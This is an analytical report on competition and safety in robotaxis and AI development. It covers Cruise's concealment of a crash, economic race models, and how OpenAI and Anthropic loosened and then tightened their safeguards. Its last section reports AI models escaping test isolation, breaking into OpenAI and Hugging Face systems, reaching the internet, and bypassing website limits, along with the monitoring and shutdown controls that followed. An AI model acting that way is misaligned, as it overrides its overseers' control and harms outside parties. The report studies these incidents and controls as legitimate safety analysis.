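Cruise, about 80 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her at about 18.6 mph. The car stopped briefly, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that a careful human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian either, but would not have driven on afterwards. The car drove on because its system wrongly recorded a collision from the side. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the edge of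 the road after this kind of side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the system from recognising this. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only after its sensors detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

Pulling over is also a control because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. Here it caused further harm because it depended on the system correctly identifying what had happened. A rule to stay stopped after any contact with a person would have avoided the dragging, although a stationary car can also cause accidents.

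More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Staff tried to show regulators a full video, but poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It showed journalists a clip that ended before its own car hit the pedestrian.

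On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* that it was suspending Cruise's driverless permits immediately. In its order, the agency said that Cruise's omission put public safety at risk. It also judged the cars unsafe, according to the Times of San Diego. The Justice Department and the SEC later opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported.

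Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that employees had intended to mislead regulators. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

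Competition may have contributed. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco and enter other cities, and its executives were preoccupied that night with news stories wrongly blaming their car for the first collision. But the law firm's review did not cover the safety of the cars, so its report does not show whether Cruise had rushed testing them. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report also omits GM's internal discussions, where evidence of pressure to earn money or beat Waymo might appear. Another explanation, from the software engineer Luu, is that Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company but clashed with what regulators expect from businesses whose failures can kill.

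A company that conceals a failure also weakens its own incentive to prevent the next one, because part of the loss it expects to bear (B in the cost model) arises only if regulators and customers find out. Telling regulators about the dragging would not have slowed Cruise's cars or its testing, so the race for speed is a poor explanation for the concealment, and fear for the company's reputation is a better one.

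### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Kusano and colleagues, who compared Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), reports their results. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent lower than for human drivers, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. A 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

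Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison included only recent human-driven cars with modern driver-assistance features, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

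Waymo employees helped write these studies, and the results depend on the human drivers chosen for comparison. Many people never report a minor crash, for example, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own, so researchers have to estimate the missing human crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids some of these problems by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal government. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection crashes, but without mileage data it cannot show which company crashes most often.

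Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 200 million miles of typical driving would lead to about 2.4 deaths on average. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide a death rate half or twice that of human drivers.

Waymo has had failures too. It recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck, and in 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains. In December 2025 it announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The recalls show that its testing let some faults reach public roads.

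### Why Waymo did better

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2015 | 2013 | 2009 |
| Main source of money | Uber, which was making large losses | GM | Alphabet |
| Miles between interventions before the Tempe crash | Under 13 | About 1,250 | About 5,600 |
| Outcome | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | Lost GM's robotaxi funding in 2024 | Still expanding |

GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Uber's unit was also well funded, so money alone does not explain the difference. A company's willingness to wait may matter more than the size of its budget. Waymo was the first company with a California permit to test without anyone in the car, but the NTSB noted in 2019 that Waymo had not yet started such tests. Alphabet could cover the cost of such delays with its advertising profits, while Uber was losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

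Waymo's lead is also a plausible explanation. Waymo started six years before Uber and had less need to take risks to catch up. But the lead may be a result of careful engineering, and Cruise took large risks with regulators despite being well ahead of Uber.

Regulation probably affected how Uber tested, since Arizona required so little of the company, but it does not easily explain the difference between Waymo and Cruise. The same California agencies regulated both companies. KQED reported that in August 2023 these agencies authorised both to expand in San Francisco. Two months later, the DMV suspended Cruise but not Waymo.

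The choices of managers and engineers are hardest to observe at Waymo. Investigators read Uber's and Cruise's internal records because both companies had serious crashes. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of Waymo, so its controls may look better partly because outsiders have seen less of them. Its low crash rate may also reflect better technology rather than more spending on controls.

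Comparing three companies cannot separate these explanations, because the companies differed in age, funding, technology and competitive position. It also cannot show the effect of competition itself, since there is no similar company that faced no rivals. It does show that competition does not force every company to the same level of safety. A better test would track crash rates in many cities before and after a second robotaxi company arrived, which would require every company to publish its mileage by city.

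### Leaving the market as a penalty

Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, almost three years after the Tempe crash. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after the San Francisco crash. Neither project survived on its own after a serious failure, and Knight Capital also lost its independence after one. Weak controls can therefore be very expensive for a company.

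The crashes were only part of the reason. Uber's unit was costly and behind its rivals before the Tempe crash, and Uber kept a stake in the technology by investing $400 million in Aurora. GM cited the time and money that robotaxis would need and the growing competition. The suspension had put Cruise further behind, but GM might eventually have given up anyway.

Customers played little part in either penalty. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after its crash, and California suspended Cruise 22 days after its own. Both victims were pedestrians, and passengers have little personal reason to avoid a taxi company whose cars endanger pedestrians. Without these suspensions, much of the harm would have been an external loss, because competition for passengers would not have made the companies bear it.

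Penalties for the people responsible were also uneven. Much of Cruise's senior leadership left within three months, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff, most of whom had nothing to do with the crash. At Uber, Business Insider found that most of the unit's leaders still had their jobs months after Herzberg's death and some had been promoted. In a September 2018 meeting, the leadership team heard that it needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

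## Economic models of competition and AI safety spending

Three economic models published in 2026 reach different conclusions about competition and safety at AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release products too early or too late. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. All three papers are theoretical and include no data on what companies spend. Their conclusions differ mainly because they use different assumptions about who pays for a failure, what a firm gains by being first, and whether anyone can recover from the harm.

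### Firms that pay for their own accidents

Tsoy's model has one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that use it. The example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the provider pays nothing. The companies act in this order:

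1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. The provider and each firm bargain over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version.
4. Each firm decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy that amount.

Safety spending pays for training data, and more data means fewer accidents, though with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety data used to train its version of the model, b sets how expensive accidents are, β sets how quickly extra data reduces them, and a covers all other costs. A safer chatbot therefore lowers a firm's cost per sale, as a cheaper machine would, so the firm can profitably sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals.

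With two firms, A and B, firm A sells

q = (2 − γ − 2c + γc′) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

where c is A's cost per sale, including fees, and c′ is B's. The number γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to almost 1 (nearly identical). In a market of size one, A's profit before paying for safety work is q². Suppose γ is 0.5, both firms have a cost of 0.4, and safety work can cut a firm's cost to 0.3.

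| Who does the safety work | A's profit | B's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| A only | 0.0860 | 0.0514 | 0.1374 |
| Both firms | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.1568 |

If only A does the work, A gains 0.0284 and B loses 0.0062, so the industry gains 0.0222. Suppose the work costs 0.025. A will pay for it, although the cost exceeds the industry's gain. B will then do the same, because the work raises its profit before that cost from 0.0514 to 0.0784. Each firm ends up with 0.0534 after paying for the work, less than the 0.0576 it started with.

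The firms would have made more profit if they had agreed not to spend, but their customers would have been worse off. With the spending, prices fall from 0.64 to 0.58, and customers gain about four times as much as the firms lose. Tsoy also compares the firms' spending with the amount that would maximise the sum of profits and customers' gains. Two firms always spend less than this amount. When γ is 0.5, competition pushes spending above it only if there are at least eight firms.

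Even this broader measure leaves out any accident harm that the firms don't pay for. Counting that harm usually strengthens the case for more safety spending, but not always. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and the extra sales lead to some accidents that no amount of spending would prevent.

Not every new rival raises spending in Tsoy's model, because each firm sells less in a crowded market and so has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents and γ is 0.5, a firm with seven rivals aims for about 28 per cent less safety data than a firm with one. In Jo's model of web browsers, firms with smaller market shares also have less reason to pay for security.

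### The provider's weak incentive

The provider's safety work helps every firm that uses its model, so doing it once can be cheaper than having each firm repeat it. But the provider earns money from this work only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Suppose the provider charges a subscription that captures half of each firm's gain, and the value of its safety data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount collected. The provider will then collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

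This does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe, because each firm aims for a certain total level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. The waste comes from many firms paying separately for similar work. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it does so much that the firms add nothing, which is more likely when it serves many firms.

Making the provider legally responsible for part of the existing accident costs would not change safety spending in this model, because the provider would raise its fees enough to pass those costs back to the firms. Liability on top of what the firms already pay would increase spending if most accidents are preventable. If they aren't, it could reduce spending by making the business less profitable. A minimum safety standard never lowers spending in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the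 AI or the provider to leave the market.

The decisive assumption is that firms pay for their accidents and can reduce those costs by spending on safety. They resemble the reactor owners who lost revenue whenever a plant shut down. In Tsoy's model, firms also gain nothing from launching first, and none can use AI to drive the others out of business. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

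### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues study when firms release a product, not how much they spend on making it safe. The control in their model is a period of testing before release, and its drawback is delay.

In one model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. In the first period, each firm either releases its product or tests it privately. Testing never identifies a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Releasing a product reveals to everyone whether it is safe, and a firm whose product proves unsafe withdraws it after one period of harm. In the second period, a firm that waited decides whether to release, based on its own test result and what happened to its rival. If both products are then on sale, the firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

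Suppose two firms each have a product with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and their technologies are so alike that either both products are safe or both are unsafe. Tests always show correctly whether a product is safe, and the first firm to release keeps 80 per cent of the market. One unit of profit is what a firm with a safe product would earn in one period if it had the market to itself. A firm alone on the market with an unsafe product pays damages of 1 unit.

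If both firms wait, each expects to earn 0.225. If only one releases early, it expects 0.26 and the other expects 0.09. If both release early, each expects 0.175. Each firm therefore expects to earn more by releasing early, whatever the other does. But when both do, each expects less than if both had waited, and they expose the public to a danger that a test would have caught.

This race depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps and how similar the technologies are. With the other numbers unchanged, the model predicts the following:

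| Share kept by the first firm | Unrelated technologies | Identical technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | Both wait, or both release early | Both release early |

The similarity of the firms' technologies matters because a head start is valuable only if the rival eventually has a safe product too. The chance that both products are safe is about 20 per cent if the technologies are unrelated and 45 per cent if they are identical. Where the table gives two possible outcomes, each firm would wait if it trusted the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in these cases to the fear of missing out.

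Conversely, when tests are unreliable and a head start is worth little, both firms can end up waiting even though they would earn more in total if one went first. Suppose the technologies are identical and have a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps only 55 per cent of the market. If one firm releases early, it expects to earn 0.02, while the firm that watches expects 0.18. If both wait, each expects about 0.07, so neither firm has a reason to go first.

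This outcome, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry, is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. If a failure would do great harm to society, and the future counts about as much as the present, society does best if both firms wait. In that case, their reluctance to go first is useful, and early release is the problem to fix.

Higher damages solve part of that problem. A firm ignores both the harm it doesn't pay for and the customer benefits it can't charge for. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society from a failure and C is the benefit to customers from a safe product, all as multiples of the firm's profit. If the harm is 12 times the profit and the benefit is twice the profit, the firm should pay 4 times its profit when the product fails. With two firms, that liability aligns their shared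 interest with society's, but each may still want to release before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour reducing first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied technology, and they suggest regulating release directly where those measures aren't enough.

The model's most important assumption is that customers tend to stay with the first product they use. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the product does further harm. If the first failure were irreversible, a rival might have no second period in which to use what it had learned.

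### From the original race model to the race for AGI

The usual argument that competition endangers AI safety follows a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each firm's score is its capability minus the slowdown from its safety precautions. The firm with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much firms dislike losing to one another.

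Suppose the leader has a capability of 3.0, its rival has 2.6, and full safety precautions reduce a firm's capability by 1 point. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can give up to 0.4 points for safety without falling behind. With a lead of more than 1 point, it could take full precautions and still win. The race is therefore most dangerous when firms have similar capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a similar race to study the effect of the number of firms. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of what the paper calls "doom". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call this kind of race static because firms choose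 their approach once and cannot adjust in response to their rivals.

The main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms can shift spending from safety to speed. Suppose two firms have 50 units each and spend 40 per cent on speed, for a total of 40 units of speed and 60 of safety. If five firms share the same 100 units, each has a smaller chance of winning and might spend 60 per cent on speed. The total is then 60 units of speed and 40 of safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

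### Why firms race for something they expect to regret

As the number of firms grows, the danger can become so great that even the winner expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and every firm loses 300 in a disaster. With a 15 per cent chance of disaster, winning is worth 85 − 45 = 40. With a 30 per cent chance, it is worth 70 − 90 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to a rival is worth −90, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it would still rather win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a disaster affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

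When every firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. It is also safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. One likely reason is that a firm with few rivals has a good chance of winning, so it puts some of the extra resources into safety to protect what it could win. In a crowded race, each firm expects its rivals to use their extra resources to go faster, and it may even cut safety to keep up.

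A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with financial support for those that remain. This would require the government to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size. That depends on how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do, neither of which anyone can measure with much confidence.

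The decisive assumptions are that the first firm to reach AGI wins an enormous prize and that a disaster harms every firm, no matter which firm causes it. Under the second assumption, a cautious firm cannot protect itself from a reckless rival, so it gains less from its own caution.

### Whether one firm can slow the race

According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Making that commitment convincing is difficult. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each stop developing more dangerous AI if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends unless profits keep growing fast enough to outweigh the danger. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may continue until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops first has little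 hope that its rival will follow soon.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match one company's slowdown, so a common rule reduces risk much more. Gan considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

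The companies in Gan's model race because each wants to win the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest for the prize while leaving the shared danger in place closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 per cent when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent.

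These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the speed the scenario assumes. The contest's large role therefore results partly from assuming a fast race.

In Gan's model, spending more on safety is a poor substitute for slowing down. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent. A company could therefore have a large safety budget and still take too much risk.

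### Why the models disagree

| | Tsoy | Choi and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | The firm that has the accident | That firm pays part and society bears the rest | Every firm, whoever causes the disaster |
| What does the first firm gain? | Nothing | More than half of the later market | An enormous prize |
| Can firms recover from the harm? | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing the product | No |
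| What does competition do? | Makes firms spend more than their combined profit justifies | Makes firms release too early, or wait for each other | Moves resources from safety to speed |

In the cost model from the first section, Tsoy's firms bear most of the loss and lose no business by being careful. In the AGI race, a careful firm may lose the whole prize and still suffer the disaster. The firms that Choi and colleagues describe fall between these two cases because they pay some damages and lose some customers by waiting.

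Each model can be right about a different risk at the same company. An AI developer might work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, release a new feature before testing it fully, and neglect a danger that would ruin every company at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable safety investment for many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that companies neglect catastrophic risks. If so, a company's total safety budget is a poor measure of competition's effect, because spending on everyday errors could rise while protection against disasters weakened.

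A merger between two close rivals could help to tell the models apart, provided that the merged company kept the same products and total resources:

- **Tsoy's model** predicts less spending on safety. Better safety in one product would no longer win sales from a competitor, only from the company's other product. In the worked example with costs of 0.4, the merged company would gain about 22 per cent less from a small improvement in either product's costs than the separate firms did.
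- **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model** predicts that the company would move resources from speed to safety, because it would have one rival fewer.
- **Choi and colleagues' model** predicts a change in release dates. The company would test for longer if the two firms had been racing to win customers, but release sooner if each had been waiting for the other to go first.

Unlike the other two models, Choi and colleagues' model also predicts that if one company's product fails in public, rivals with similar technology should become more cautious about releasing theirs, while rivals with very different technology should react less. Researchers could test this more easily than the predictions about spending, because companies announce their release dates.

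## What AI developers did with their safeguards in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for handling AI models that could do serious harm. In 2025 and early 2026, both companies loosened these rules by making their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. Later in 2026 they tightened their controls, mostly after their own models did things they were not allowed to do. OpenAI twice paused part of its training, and Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests. Competition was one stated reason for the earlier loosening, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered because the evidence covers few companies, comes mostly from the companies themselves and includes almost no spending figures.

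### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its main safety rules, which cover models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

OpenAI's update added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

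There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a rival's unguarded model already helps criminals write malicious software, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's safeguard prevents less harm but still inconveniences honest customers. But if every developer followed the same policy, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. A second unguarded model may also do more damage than the first if it is more capable or easier to use. And OpenAI's own leadership, advised by an internal safety group, would decide whether the company had met the clause's conditions.

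The promise to announce any adjustment makes the clause partly checkable. The major safety documents OpenAI published in August and November 2026 describe stricter requirements.

The 2025 update also removed persuasion, such as using AI for political manipulation, from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, including limits on political campaigning with its products.

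### Shorter safety reviews

OpenAI published the update shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says its testing has to keep up because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built a growing set of automated tests to do this and says experts still carry out "deep dives".

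A shorter review can be as effective as a longer one, because a computer can run in an hour tests that once took a team weeks. But automated tests mostly check for problems that people have already thought of. If experts had a 10 per cent chance of finding an unexpected flaw in each week of probing, they would have a 72 per cent chance of finding it within twelve weeks. Whether OpenAI's reviews became less effective depends on how many such flaws they missed, which nobody outside the company can count.

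More frequent releases can also raise the risk on their own. If each review misses a serious flaw 1 per cent of the time, a company will miss one about every 50 years if it releases two models a year, and about every eight years if it releases twelve. Trading firms faced the same problem when exchanges kept changing their rules in 2012.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards required for models above a certain capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which covered both training and releasing more powerful models.

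Anthropic made smaller changes first. In March 2025 it added new capability thresholds but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main dangers did not depend on one. Given the timing, the old standard may have been hard to meet on schedule, though Anthropic does not say so.

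The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise to pause with two lists. The first contains safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

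A separate announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company could not easily meet the requirements for the higher levels. The last reason is only partly about competition. Anthropic cites a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", which would be true even for a company with no rivals. Anthropic also says it adopted its third level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

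In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Together, these accounts suggest that Anthropic weakened its promise because of the pressure it expected, before competition had made its existing safeguards too expensive. A study that looked only at current costs would miss this effect of competition.

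### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
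| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. The race models predict the greatest danger in that situation. The first commitment follows the logic of the original race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

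The second commitment could help careful companies trust one another, but only if each can see what the others are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says developers can help by investing in clear demonstrations of their own safety.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's voluntary commitments were worth much. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented the policy revision as part of an industry-wide trend, though its main example was Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed them for the race itself,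 saying they had spent years stalling regulation that would have bound everyone.

Anthropic's new policy makes a weaker promise, but its controls may not become weaker. The company says it will keep or improve its existing safeguards whatever other companies do. The policy also requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to grade its own progress towards public safety goals. Customers and regulators may therefore see more of its controls than before, which gives it some reason to keep them strong.

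But Anthropic can easily change the policy. It had revised it four more times by 8 July 2026, though it kept the section on competitors. Outsiders who want to hold the company to the policy have to keep checking which version applies.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This was the first of several incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down or restrict their work.

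| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The same incident, and signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking ability |
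| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised security concerns |
| October | Anthropic suspended live web access in internal evaluations | Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning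 and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools.

Another model gained limited internet access on 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the research model did this through a configuration error. It had been working on a search exercise and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the run took about two and a half hours.

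That was slow by OpenAI's own standard. In August it had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. It is unclear whether this alert had top priority, but as at Citigroup, the monitoring worked much better than the response.

In November, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and work stops automatically if the monitoring system finds that a model has reached the internet. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off-switch. If the central system fails, the models stop too. The automatic stop may matter more than the faster off-switch if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, because the off-switch helps only once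 someone has decided to use it.

OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety falls short. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the detailed evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

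Anthropic's change was narrower. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations but did not announce a pause in training.

### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents explain these decisions best, since each pause or restriction followed an unexpected action by a model. The new controls mostly address how that action happened. OpenAI's response to the July incident went further than Knight's response to its 2011 warning, but OpenAI still had a second escape within three months.

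OpenAI paused in August, apparently without being forced to by rivals. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, did not match the pause and replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At least one AI developer has therefore been willing to slow down alone, although Axios noted that neither company was stopping its work altogether.

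*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. This explanation fits the earlier incidents, but government pressure may also have contributed, since the company had an obvious reason to look responsible that week.

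Developers also faced pressure from employees, which the cost model in the first section leaves out. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) includes resignations and public warnings from former researchers in its account of OpenAI's growing caution. If skilled staff leave a company they consider reckless, weak controls harm the company even when customers don't notice.

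There is little sign that customers demanded the pauses. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. A company in that position loses fewer sales by delaying a new model, so pausing may have cost OpenAI less than it would have in a slower market.

Customers did react to a different kind of restriction earlier in the year. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use. Meanwhile, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart, so Anthropic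 seems to have gained many small customers after losing a large one. The public can easily understand a limit on military use, but few people would download an app because its developer monitors training runs carefully.

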